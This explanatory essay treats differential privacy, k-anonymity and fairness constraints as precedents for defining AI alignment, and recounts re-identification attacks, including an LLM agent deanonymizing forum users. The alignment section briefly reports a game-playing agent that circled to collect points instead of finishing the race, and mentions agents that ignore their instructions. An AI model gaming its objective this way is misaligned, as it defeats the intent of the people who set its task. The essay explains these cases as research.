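# Differential privacy and formal fairness as precedents for defining AI alignment

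## What it means to define a value formally

Computer scientists have given mathematical definitions to privacy and fairness, two values that people otherwise argue about in words. Privacy in data analysis has one core definition, differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what a system publishes. Fairness has several, some of which provably conflict. AI alignment, loosely the property that an AI system acts as the relevant people intend or value, has no agreed definition, although researchers have begun to propose formal ones and prove theorems about them. Whether alignment will come to resemble privacy or fairness is still open and depends a good deal on what people expect a formal definition to do.

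At a minimum, a formal definition replaces a word with a condition on a system. For a lending program, "fair" might be replaced by the condition that, among applicants who would repay, the program refuses the same share in each of two groups, to within one percentage point. Nobody can prove that a program is fair without a definition like this. With it, an engineer can try to prove that a program meets the condition, and an auditor with the right records can show that a program violates it. People who disagree about fairness can still agree about whether the condition holds.

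Mathematics cannot prove that a formal definition matches the value people cared about, because a proof relates precise statements, and "privacy", as a patient uses the word, is not precise. Support for the definition has to come from cases. A case counts against it if the condition holds and somebody still has a plain grievance, or if the condition fails and nobody has cause to complain. If enough such cases turn up, the definition has to be abandoned, or its defenders have to claim less for it.

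Three tests help in judging a formal definition of a value. The first is whether a useful system can meet it. A hospital can guarantee that its publications reveal nothing about any patient by publishing nothing, but a definition that only such a hospital satisfies is of little interest. The second test, composition, is what happens to the guarantee when several systems that each satisfy the definition deal with the same people. The third, coverage, is how much of the everyday value the definition captures. Coverage is a matter of judgement, while the other two mostly are not.

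### Removing the names

Organizations that share records about people have commonly relied on an informal standard of privacy, which is to delete names, addresses and telephone numbers and treat the rest as anonymous. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) describes the best-known failure of this standard. In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, held medical records on about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data were anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid twenty dollars for the voter list of the city of Cambridge. Both files gave each person's ZIP code (the US postal code), birth date and sex. Six people on the voter list had the same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men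 lived in his ZIP code, so the medical record with those three values had to be his. Sweeney also estimated from 1990 census data that the same three facts uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

The episode is messier than most retellings suggest. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, the epidemiologist Barth-Jones (2012) pointed out that the voter list held 54,805 names in a city of roughly 99,000 people. Weld was the only match on the list, but people in his ZIP code who weren't on it could also have matched. Barth-Jones calculated a 62% chance that no other 50-year-old man in the ZIP code shared Weld's birthday. News coverage settled the match, because Weld had collapsed in public at a college commencement and the papers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis. Barth-Jones also cites a later estimate by Philippe Golle that puts the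 national figure at 63% rather than 87%.

He takes all this as a reason to trust de-identification under the federal health-privacy rules that followed in 2003, and he may well have been right, when he wrote, about how often such attacks succeed against ordinary patients. But his argument is a weak defence of the older, informal standard, because a newspaper report is outside information just as a voter list is, and the Commission controlled neither. How well deleting names protects people depends on what strangers happen to know, which no publisher of data can check.

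It also varies with how much work strangers are willing to do, and language models have made some of that work cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarized the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, deleted the direct identifiers and gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Lermen and colleagues concede that these users were much easier to find than most people who post under a pseudonym, because they had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn. A more realistic trial used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. The agent identified 9 of 33 scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches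 by hand.

### k-anonymity

Sweeney responded by replacing the informal standard with a precise condition. She called the attributes that an outsider could also find elsewhere, such as ZIP code, birth date and sex, *quasi-identifiers*. A table is *k-anonymous* if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least *k* times, so that each record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least *k* − 1 others. The publisher achieves this by making values coarser, so ZIP code 13053 becomes 130xx and age 31 becomes "30s". The diagnoses, which medical researchers most want, stay exact. Several working systems produced such tables, which showed that the condition was feasible to meet.

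Coverage was. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, constructed a table for a fictitious hospital with *k* = 4. Two of its three groups look like this, without the column for nationality, which is blank throughout:

| Record | ZIP code | Age | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130xx | under 30 | heart disease |
| 2 | 130xx | under 30 | heart disease |
| 3 | 130xx | under 30 | viral infection |
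| 4 | 130xx | under 30 | viral infection |
| 5 | 130xx | 30s | cancer |
| 6 | 130xx | 30s | cancer |
| 7 | 130xx | 30s | cancer |
| 8 | 130xx | 30s | cancer |

Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, who is 31 and lives in 13053. She cannot tell which of records 5 to 8 is his, but all four list cancer, so she learns his diagnosis even though the table satisfies the condition. Records 1 to 4 can also reveal a diagnosis. If Alice knows that a 21-year-old patient from the area is Japanese, and that heart disease is very rare among Japanese people, she can conclude that the patient has a viral infection.

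Sweeney had acknowledged that k-anonymity blocks direct linking but might leave other inferences possible. Machanavajjhala and colleagues roughly estimate how common these are. In a table of 60,000 records with three possible diagnoses unrelated to the other attributes, and with *k* = 5, about one group in 81 will have the same diagnosis throughout, which exposes about 740 people. They propose *ℓ-diversity*, which also requires each group to contain a good spread of diagnoses.

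The repair does not address composition. In *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) imagined two hospitals in one city, one of which publishes a 4-anonymous table and the other a 6-anonymous table. An employer knows the age and ZIP code of a worker who recently visited both. She matches four records at one hospital and six at the other, and the only diagnosis on both lists is AIDS, so she learns the worker's diagnosis even though each hospital followed its rule. Sweeney had warned about one organization publishing the same data twice, and advised it to build the later release on the earlier one. But hospitals acting independently may not know what the other has published. When Ganta and colleagues ran the attack on two census databases, k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and another variant all proved vulnerable. They also showed that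 publishing data does not inherently create this problem, since differential privacy provably resists such attacks, whatever else the attacker knows. A definition with that property lets each organization design its own release without tracking everyone else's.

### Social values as constraints

In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, a 2020 summary of the research agenda in their book *The Ethical Algorithm*, Kearns and Roth turned this kind of experience into a general programme of writing a social value down as a mathematical condition and making that condition part of the algorithm. They start from the fact that a machine learning procedure searches a vast space of possible models for one that scores well on a stated objective, usually a proxy for accuracy or profit. We can be confident of little else about the resulting model. If the objective is average error and no model fits two populations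 equally well, the procedure will favour the larger population because it contributes more to the average, even if nobody intends that result.

The remedy is to change the problem that the computer solves. Kearns gave an example in Brookings' *The Ethical Algorithm* (2020), the transcript of a public conversation at a Washington think tank. A lender wants to protect creditworthy applicants from refusal. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the share of such applicants that a model refuses in group A and in group B. The lender then looks for the model that solves

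minimize the overall error, subject to |*r*(A) − *r*(B)| ≤ *γ*

where *γ* is the largest gap the lender will tolerate, say one percentage point. Lowering *γ* makes the constraint stricter and, if the data are sound, tends to cost some accuracy. Plotting that cost for a range of values shows the available compromises. Kearns and Roth think the choice among them belongs to people, as does the choice of the condition itself.

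The fairness constraint applies to what the model does, regardless of its inputs. US law forbids lenders to use race as an input, and Kearns and Roth think such rules make the same mistake as deleting names to anonymize data. Other attributes reveal race (a ZIP code is a fairly accurate proxy), and withholding race can make matters worse because a single model must then fit populations that differ.

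Some failures call for better data rather than a constraint. In the Brookings conversation, Roth gives the example of a health-care product that was supposed to predict patients' health but instead predicted their medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so their costs were lower than those of equally sick white patients, and the product underestimated their needs. Better data on patients' health would have made the product both fairer and more accurate.

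In 2020, Kearns and Roth called differential privacy a success story, while granting that it leaves out part of what people mean by privacy, as any single formal definition would. They saw no broad agreement on the right definitions of fairness. Their letter lists AI safety, explainability and accountability among the topics that nobody had yet formalized convincingly.

### Counting a classifier's mistakes

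Most of the fairness conditions that researchers have studied are statements about error rates. A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into categories, here loan applicants into those it expects to default and those it expects to repay. Suppose that it judges 100 applicants, with these invented results:

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts default; lender refuses | 16 | 8 | 24 |
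| Classifier predicts repayment; lender lends | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome. Here the outcome is default, and 20 of 100 people default, so the base rate is 20%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the classifier flags. Eight of the 80 people who would repay are refused, so this rate is 10%. ("Positive" means that the classifier predicts the outcome, even if the outcome is bad.) Kearns's lender holds the false positive rate equal between groups. The *false negative rate* is the share of defaulters whom the classifier misses. It misses 4 of 20, so this rate is 20%.

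Another measure is the share of flagged applicants who would really have defaulted, which is 16 of 24, or two thirds. The other eight are the same mistaken refusals counted in the false positive rate, but here they are divided by the 24 applicants flagged instead of the 80 who would have repaid. An applicant who would have repaid is likely to care about the eight in 80, while a loan officer deciding whether to trust a flag will care about the eight in 24. When two groups have different base rates of default, much of the argument about fairness is over which of these fractions should be equal across the groups. The false positive rate is also hard to measure, even when it is clearly defined, because a lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

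### What alignment could mean

Nobody can draw up a table like that for alignment in general, because people do not agree on what would count as an error. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that alignment is usually described as AI systems acting in accordance with human intentions or values, and it matters a great deal which one is meant. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) objects more broadly that the term has several meanings, so disagreements about what is good are mistaken for technical ones.

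The word "misalignment" has the same problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes between deviating from a target that somebody specified and causing harm. An agent that ignores its instructions and happens to do some good is misaligned only in the first sense. The paper recommends specifying the target beforehand, since it is easy to reconstruct an intention that suits the outcome. A formal definition needs this too, because a condition that people fill in after the event can never fail.

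*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six possible targets for alignment. The narrowest is *instructions*, where the agent does what a person tells it to do. This is comparatively easy to check but covers little. For example, an agent trained to maximize its score in the racing game CoastRunners circled to collect points and never finished the race. Under *expressed intentions*, the agent does what the person means. This requires it to understand a great deal about language and custom, and it still goes wrong when the person is misinformed or means harm. The broadest target is *values*, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or a society.

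Gabriel considers three other possible targets for alignment, between intentions and values, and finds a problem with each. *Revealed preferences*, which people show through their behaviour, include the preferences of addicts. *Informed preferences*, which a person would have if rational and well informed, may still be cruel. A person's objective *interests* may be served by theft. Gabriel favours values, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse, and regards finding a fair way to choose those principles as the central problem.

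## How differential privacy turns privacy into an inequality

The attacks on k-anonymity all relied on something the attacker knew beforehand, such as a neighbour's age or a worker's ZIP code. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. This goal covers every kind of outside knowledge, so a publisher who met it would not need to guess what attackers know.

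Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet Dalenius's goal, even though practical encryption schemes can meet a very similar one under reasonable assumptions about what computers cannot do. Five years after Dalenius, Goldwasser and Micali defined encryption as secure if an eavesdropper who sees the coded message learns nothing about the original that she couldn't have learned without the coded message.

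### The impossibility theorem

In Dwork's example, a person's exact height is sensitive. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and an attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. He learns little from the tip alone, but once he looks up the Lithuanian average, he knows her height. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, so its publisher could not have protected her by treating her record more carefully.

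*On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) sets out the general argument in full, using the published answers as the key to a code. In a toy version, a hospital is about to publish whether more than half of its patients went home within a week, and outsiders think either answer is equally likely. An attacker wants to learn whether Bob has cancer. An informant who has seen the records tells the attacker only whether the answers to these two questions match, meaning both are "yes" or both are "no". Before the hospital publishes, this tip is no help to the attacker, because a match is equally likely whether or not Bob has cancer. Afterwards, the attacker can combine the tip with the published answer to work out Bob's diagnosis.

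Dwork and Naor do the same with a long list of answers. They extract a string of nearly random bits from it and use the string to mask a secret of the same length. Adding noise to the answers doesn't prevent the attack. As long as the noisy answers are close to the true ones, an error-correcting code lets the attacker recover the same key, and if they are far from the true ones the database is no longer useful. The theorem therefore covers every mechanism that reliably teaches people something they could not have guessed. (It does require that the secret be hard to guess from the published answers alone, since otherwise there is no privacy left to lose.)

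Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived". They argue that "the obstacle is usefulness itself", but they don't conclude that people should give up on limiting disclosure. Encryption avoids this obstacle because the intended recipient holds a key that the eavesdropper lacks. With a database, the analyst and the attacker may be the same person reading the same tables.

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that is more troubling in practice because it needs no informant. An attacker knows that Alice smokes but not whether she has lung disease. A medical study finds a strong correlation between smoking and lung disease, and the attacker concludes that Alice is at high risk. By Dalenius's standard, the study has breached her privacy, even if she never took part in it. The only way to prevent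 that breach is to keep the study from finding the correlation, but people run medical studies to find such correlations.

### Weakening the goal

Dwork and McSherry responded with a weaker requirement. It limits the difference that Alice's own record makes, rather than what an observer can learn about her. A bad disclosure may still occur, but its probability must be almost the same whether or not she joins the database.

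Dwork and colleagues published the definition in March 2006, in the original version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity*, under the name *ε-indistinguishability*. Dwork's paper with the impossibility theorem and the present name came out that July, but she states in its acknowledgements that the theorem, which was joint work with Naor, had motivated differential privacy. The field's successful definition therefore began as a retreat from a goal that its inventors had found impossible.

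Researchers had to weaken their definition of privacy considerably. *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, Geambasu's graduate course at Columbia University, covers some of the intermediate definitions. One requires that an observer learn nothing about a participant that he would not have learned without her record. Taken literally, this means that removing a record must not change the probability of any output. But then a publisher could remove all the records one at a time without changing those probabilities, so the output would not depend on the data.

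Another option is to protect most participants completely, for example by publishing the full records of a few people chosen at random. Dwork and colleagues call this a "lottery" philosophy and object to it because every use of the mechanism sacrifices somebody's privacy. They instead let every record influence the output, but cap how much.

### The definition

A *mechanism* is a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and publishes an answer. Two datasets are *neighbouring* if they differ only in one person's record, which one of them contains and the other lacks. A mechanism *M* satisfies *ε-differential privacy* if, for all neighbouring datasets *D* and *D′* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

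Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*]

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) is a positive number that the publisher chooses as a matter of policy. A smaller ε gives more privacy. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so ε = 0.1 lets a probability rise by about 10.5%. Either dataset can be *D*, so the inequality also limits how far a probability can fall.

In another of Dwork's examples, an insurer consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. Let *D* contain her record, let *D′* be the same dataset without it, and let *S* be the set of outputs that would lead the insurer to refuse her. If the chance of refusal is 10% without her record, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most 11.05% with it. The insurer may still refuse her because of what it learns from the data about people like her, but withholding her record would have done almost nothing to prevent that.

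The condition has to hold for every set *S* because an average can hide one person's complete loss of privacy. Dwork and colleagues consider a mechanism that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's record. Changing Bob's record alters the output only when the mechanism picks Bob, which happens one time in *n*, so the two output distributions are very close by the usual statistical measures. Yet every run publishes someone's record. Differential privacy rules this mechanism out. If *S* is the set of outputs that show Bob's record, its probability is 1/*n* when he is in the dataset and zero when he isn't, so the first probability can't be bounded by a multiple of the second, as the definition requires.

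Each dataset is fixed, so the probabilities come entirely from the mechanism's random choices. The definition therefore rules out publishing exact statistics. If the true count is 200 with Bob and 199 without him, a mechanism that publishes exact counts outputs 200 with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Any k-anonymous table produced by a fixed rule fails in the same way, unless the rule ignores the data.

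The inequality compares the output probabilities of one mechanism on two datasets and contains no term for an attacker. Those probabilities are the same even if the reader already knows every record except Bob's, will buy a voter list ten years from now, or has unlimited computing power. The reader must not see the mechanism's coin flips, but the publisher can ensure that.

The meaning of ε depends on which datasets count as neighbouring. In the original paper, two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in the contents of one person's record, rather than in whether that record is present. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record becomes a guarantee of 2ε for replacing one. Two organizations that both report ε = 1 may therefore be promising different levels of privacy.

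### Randomized response

Social scientists had a mechanism of this kind decades before computer scientists had the definition. Warner proposed *randomized response* in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. In a common version, each respondent privately flips a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and gives the answer that the second coin dictates, "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives the true answer three times in four:

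| | Probability of answering "yes" | Probability of answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| True answer is "yes" | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| True answer is "no" | 1/4 | 3/4 |

In either column, the larger probability is three times the smaller. The other respondents flip their own coins, so their answers don't affect this ratio. The mechanism is differentially private with e^ε = 3, which makes ε the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. (Everyone knows who took part in the survey, so the neighbouring datasets here differ in one person's true answer.)

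For any other ε, the respondent in Dwork and colleagues' scheme tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 0.1 that is 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip. At ε = 10 she gives a false answer about once in 22,000 times, which leaves her very little plausible deniability.

The researcher can still learn about the group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 respondents have done the embarrassing thing. On average, 150 of them will answer "yes", and so will 200 of the other 800, making 350. The researcher sees only the 350. She reasons that about 500 people answered at random, which accounts for 250 of the yeses, and that the remaining 100 came from the 500 who answered truthfully. She therefore estimates the true rate at 20%, or 200 people. Because the coin flips are random, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 27 people.

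### A count with Laplace noise

In randomized response, nobody collects the true answers. If respondents trust someone with them, that person can publish a far more accurate count by adding noise once, to the total. Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from the *Laplace distribution*, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At scale 1/ε, the likelihood of noise *y* is proportional to e^(−ε|*y*|), so changing *y* by one changes the likelihood by a factor of at most e^ε.

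Privacy follows almost directly from that fact. Say the true count is 200 with Bob's record and 199 without it. To publish some value *t*, the mechanism must draw noise of *t* − 200 in the first case and *t* − 199 in the second. The two noise values are one unit apart, so whatever *t* is, its likelihoods under the two datasets differ by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = ln 3, a published value of 201.5 is three times as likely if Bob's record is in the dataset, and a value of 197 is three times as likely if it isn't.

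The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = ln 3 that is about 1.3 people, compared with 27 for randomized response at the same ε. At ε = 0.1 it is about 14. This noise does not depend on the size of the dataset, so the relative error is much larger for small groups than for large ones. An error of 14 would make a count of 20 people useless but would hardly matter in a count of 20,000.

For other statistics, the publisher scales the noise to the *sensitivity*, which is the most that adding or removing one person's record can change the answer. A noise scale of sensitivity divided by ε is always enough. In Geambasu's example of counting both the people in a room with brown eyes and the people taller than six feet, one person can change both counts, so the sensitivity is 2. A table of counts for every eye colour has a sensitivity of only 1, however many colours it lists, because each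 person has only one. Dwork credits Nissim and Smith with first noticing that such tables have low sensitivity, and recalls that this was pivotal in convincing her the approach could work. One billionaire can greatly change a total of incomes, so the publisher has to cap each person's contribution before adding noise.

### What ε means for an observer

Few people have a feeling for whether ε = 1 is a lot. Bayes' rule gives one way to read the number. Imagine an observer who already knows every record except Bob's and wonders whether Bob's is in the dataset too, which could be sensitive in itself if the dataset lists the patients of an addiction clinic. The observer's *odds* are the probability that Bob is in it divided by the probability that he isn't. On seeing the output, the observer should multiply the odds by

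Pr[this output, with Bob's record] / Pr[this output, without Bob's record]

Differential privacy keeps that ratio between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the observer's odds can move by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. The table converts this into probabilities.

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can change | A belief of 1% can rise to | A belief of 50% can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
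| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

At ε = 0.1, the observer's belief about Bob can change only a little. At ε = 1, he may learn something, but a remote suspicion stays remote. At ε = 10, he could go from a remote suspicion to near certainty, and the definition would still be satisfied. These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less, but in that case something other than the theorem is protecting Bob. Geambasu suggests ε = 0.1 as a rule of thumb for simple statistics and reports that machine learning needs 1 or even 10, but warns that the usual interpretations all assume a low ε. Describing a machine learning model as "differentially private" is therefore not very informative unless ε is stated.

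The table also assumes that the observer knows all the other records. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) explains that, without further assumptions, we cannot separate what an observer learns about the population from what the observer learns because a particular person took part. Suppose an insurer puts everyone's chance of lung disease at 5%, reads a study published with ε = 0.1, and raises its estimate for smokers to 20%. For Alice, who smokes, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 1 to 4, a factor of 4.75, although the table seems to allow a factor of only 1.105. This does not violate differential privacy, because the insurer would have reached almost the same estimate if Alice had not taken part.

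For observers in general, then, we have to compare what an observer concludes with Alice's record in the data to what he concludes without it. Kasiviswanathan and Smith made this comparison precise in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008). Whatever the observer believed beforehand, the probabilities he assigns to any statement in the two cases differ by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 at ε = 0.1. They also proved a rough converse for small ε, so limiting this difference is essentially equivalent to satisfying the inequality. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same kind of comparison for the methods of the 2020 US census, and its results hold even if people's records are related, as those of a family usually are.

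Some critics think a definition of privacy should also cover the insurer's inference about Alice. Dwork and her colleagues left it out because including it had made Dalenius's goal impossible.

### The δ version

The most widely used variant of the definition adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side:

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

People often read this as ε-differential privacy that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which is roughly right. Its main attraction is that it allows more kinds of noise. Many analysts would like to add noise from the normal distribution, whose extreme values are rarer than those of Laplace noise of similar size. But far out in the tails of two normal curves with slightly different centres, the ratio of their heights grows without limit, so no ε covers every output. A small δ can cover the exceptions because they hardly ever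 occur.

δ does not restrict what happens on those rare occasions. An output that would be impossible without Bob's record may now occur with probability δ, and that output can be the record itself. A mechanism that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing about that person, satisfies the new inequality even with ε = 0. With a million people and δ equal to one in a million, it exposes one person per run on average, like the lottery. Geambasu therefore calls δ = 1/*n* dangerous and δ = 1/*n*² generally acceptable. For a million people, the smaller value reduces the chance that this mechanism exposes anyone to about one in a million. A well-designed mechanism with normal noise doesn't publish records at any value of δ, but nobody can tell that from ε and δ alone.

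### Further processing

Once a mechanism has published its output, people will do things to it. They may round it, combine it with a voter list or train a model on it. None of this can weaken the guarantee, as long as they don't go back to the original records. Let *g* be any procedure that they apply to the output, let *S* be any set of final results, and let *T* be the set of outputs that *g* turns into a result in *S*. Then

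Pr[*g*(*M*(*D*)) in *S*] = Pr[*M*(*D*) in *T*]
≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *T*] = e^ε · Pr[*g*(*M*(*D′*)) in *S*]

If *g* is randomized, the argument applies to each outcome of its coin flips, and so to the average over them. The second line relies on the definition covering every set of outputs, since nobody can predict which *T* a stranger's procedure will produce. The same two lines work with δ added.

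Deleting names lacked this property. An AI agent like the one that identified Hacker News users, which searches the web and matches what it finds against a published file, is another *g*, and so is any better agent that someone builds later. Geambasu points out that companies can train a model with differential privacy and then share it between teams, or keep it after they delete the raw data, without any further loss of privacy. Running a new query on the original records does lose more privacy, because each answer has its own ε and in the simplest accounting these add up.

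## How privacy losses add up over many uses

A publisher usually answers more than one question about a dataset, and answers that each reveal almost nothing can reveal a lot together. Suppose a hospital publishes the same count with fresh Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 whenever somebody asks. One answer is off by about 14 people, which hides whether the count includes Bob. But the average of 10,000 answers is off by only about 0.14, which is usually close enough to reveal the exact count. The hospital could prevent this by giving the same noisy answer each time, but an attacker can do similar damage by asking many different questions.

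### Reconstructing a dataset from its statistics

Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003, three years before the definition of differential privacy appeared, that an attacker can uncover most of the secrets in a dataset by combining many inexact answers. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. Suppose an attacker knows everything about *n* people except one secret each, such as whether they have a certain disease. He can only ask for counts, such as how many people with brown hair and an August birthday have the disease, and each answer may be wrong by up to 5% of *n*. If he asks about every possible group, he can still recover at least 80% of the secrets.

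With 100 people, each answer is within five of the truth. The attacker looks for any list of 100 guesses whose counts are within five of every answer he received. At least one exists, because the true list fits. A list that is wrong about 21 people must be wrong in the same direction about at least 11 of them. Suppose it marks 11 ill people as healthy. One of the attacker's questions covered exactly those 11 people. The true count was 11, so the answer was at least 6, but the list gives a count of 0, so the attacker discards it. Lists with more errors fail in the same way, so any list he keeps is wrong about at most 20 people.

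Nobody could ask that many questions, since 100 people form about 10³⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack is practical because the number of random questions it needs is only proportional to *n*, and a standard optimization method finds the guesses quickly. It works only if the errors in the answers are well below √*n*, which is 100 in a dataset of 10,000 people. Random sampling alone produces errors of about that size, so a publisher who keeps the noise too small for analysts to notice leaves the data open to this attack. Researchers have successfully attacked Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent reconstruction with less noise than the theory recommends.

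Larger errors stop this attack but don't guarantee privacy. A publisher who answers every question from a random half of the records prevents anyone from recovering three quarters of the secrets, yet may expose everybody in that half. The theorem does establish that no definition of privacy can allow unlimited questions with small, fixed noise, so a workable definition has to account for how much the publisher has already revealed.

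### Basic composition

Differential privacy does this with a short calculation. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be two ε-differentially private mechanisms with separate coin flips, and let *D* and *D′* be neighbouring datasets. The probability of seeing output *y*₁ from the first and *y*₂ from the second is the product of their probabilities, so

Pr[*y*₁ and *y*₂ from *D*] / Pr[*y*₁ and *y*₂ from *D′*]
= (Pr[*M*₁(*D*) = *y*₁] / Pr[*M*₁(*D′*) = *y*₁]) · (Pr[*M*₂(*D*) = *y*₂] / Pr[*M*₂(*D′*) = *y*₂])
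≤ e^ε · e^ε = e^(2ε)

Adding up the probabilities of the output pairs in any set gives the original definition for the two mechanisms together, with 2ε in place of ε. For *k* mechanisms, the bound is the sum of their ε values, or *k*ε if the values are equal. This result is called *basic composition*.

Analysts usually choose their next question after seeing the last answer. Roth's lecture notes *Composition Theorems* (2011) show that the calculation still works in this case. Once *y*₁ is known, the analyst's choice of second mechanism is settled, and whichever one she chose is ε-differentially private, so the second ratio is still at most e^ε. The two mechanisms can also use different databases. If Alice's hospital and her bank each publish something, the same multiplication bounds what the two publications together reveal about her participation.

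The basic composition bound can't be improved without changing the guarantee, as Smith (2025) notes in *Advanced Composition*. Suppose Bob uses randomized response with e^ε = 3 to answer the same question *k* times, flipping new coins each time. A run of *k* yeses is 3^*k* times as likely if his true answer is "yes" as if it is "no", which is the most that basic composition allows. At ε = 0.1, ten answers have a total ε of 1 and a hundred have a total of 10. A total of 10 could turn a 1% suspicion that Bob's record is in the data into near certainty.

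k-anonymity has no rule like this. In the two-hospital attack, no formula turns the guarantees of a 4-anonymous and a 6-anonymous table into one for the pair. Ganta and colleagues trace the failure to two features of such tables: they publish exact diagnoses, and an outsider can work out which group a person belongs to. If one hospital switched to differential privacy with a small ε, Alice's record there would add little to what an outsider could learn from the two releases, but the switch could not undo the harm that the other hospital's table does by itself.

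### Advanced composition

Basic composition allows for the possibility that every answer makes Bob's presence look more likely, or that every answer makes it look less likely. Usually there are some of each, so their effects partly cancel. To measure this, we define the *privacy loss* of each answer as the natural logarithm of its probability ratio. The total loss is the sum of the individual losses, because the ratios multiply.

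In randomized response at ε = 0.1, a respondent tells the truth 52.5% of the time. The privacy loss is 0.1 for a true answer and −0.1 for a false one, so it averages about 0.005, a twentieth of the worst case. Over 100 answers, the total loss averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about one in 10²⁸.

Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, extended this reasoning to every differentially private mechanism. They proved that the average loss from one use is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² when ε is small. They then applied a standard inequality that limits how far a sum of bounded random steps can stray from its average, even if each step depends on earlier ones. If the publisher accepts a small probability δ′ of a larger loss, *k* uses at ε together satisfy the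 δ version of the definition with δ = δ′ and a total of

ε′ = ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ′)) + *k*ε(e^ε − 1)

The first term allows for losses that exceed the average by chance, and the second is the average loss, which grows in proportion to the number of uses. For 100 uses at ε = 0.1, with δ′ equal to one in a million, the first term is 0.1 × √(200 × 13.8), or about 5.26, and the second is 100 × 0.1 × 0.105, or about 1.05. The total is about 6.3, compared with 10 from simple addition. The table gives results for other numbers of uses with the same δ′.

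| Number of uses | ε of each use | Total by basic composition | Total by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 27.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 6.3 |

For ten uses, the advanced formula gives a larger total than simple addition, and a publisher can use whichever is smaller. At ε = 0.1, the advanced formula starts to help at 35 uses. It helps most when there are many uses, each with a very small ε, as in the last row. A total of 6.3 is still a weak guarantee because, even ignoring δ′, a 1% suspicion could grow to about 85%. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2015) later gave the exact bound and mechanisms that reach it.

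The square root matters most for accuracy. To keep the total privacy loss fixed over *k* answers, a publisher must add noise to each answer in proportion to *k* under basic composition, but only roughly in proportion to √*k* under advanced composition. For about *n* questions, the noise is around √*n*, which is roughly where Dinur and Nissim's practical attack stops working. So for questions like theirs, differential privacy requires little more noise than any publisher would need to prevent reconstruction.

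### Running a budget

A *privacy budget* is the total ε that a publisher will allow across all uses of a dataset. A program called an accountant subtracts the ε of each use from what remains and refuses any request that would exceed the remainder. If the budget is 1, a count released at ε = 0.2 leaves 0.8 for all other uses.

Publishing a single statistic often uses the privacy budget several times. Geambasu describes one way to publish an average: use half of the allotted ε for a noisy sum and half for a noisy count, then divide the sum by the count. The publisher can compute a variance from two averages, each using half of the allotted ε. If nobody knows the range of the values, the publisher must also use some of ε to estimate it, because the amount of noise depends on how much one person can contribute.

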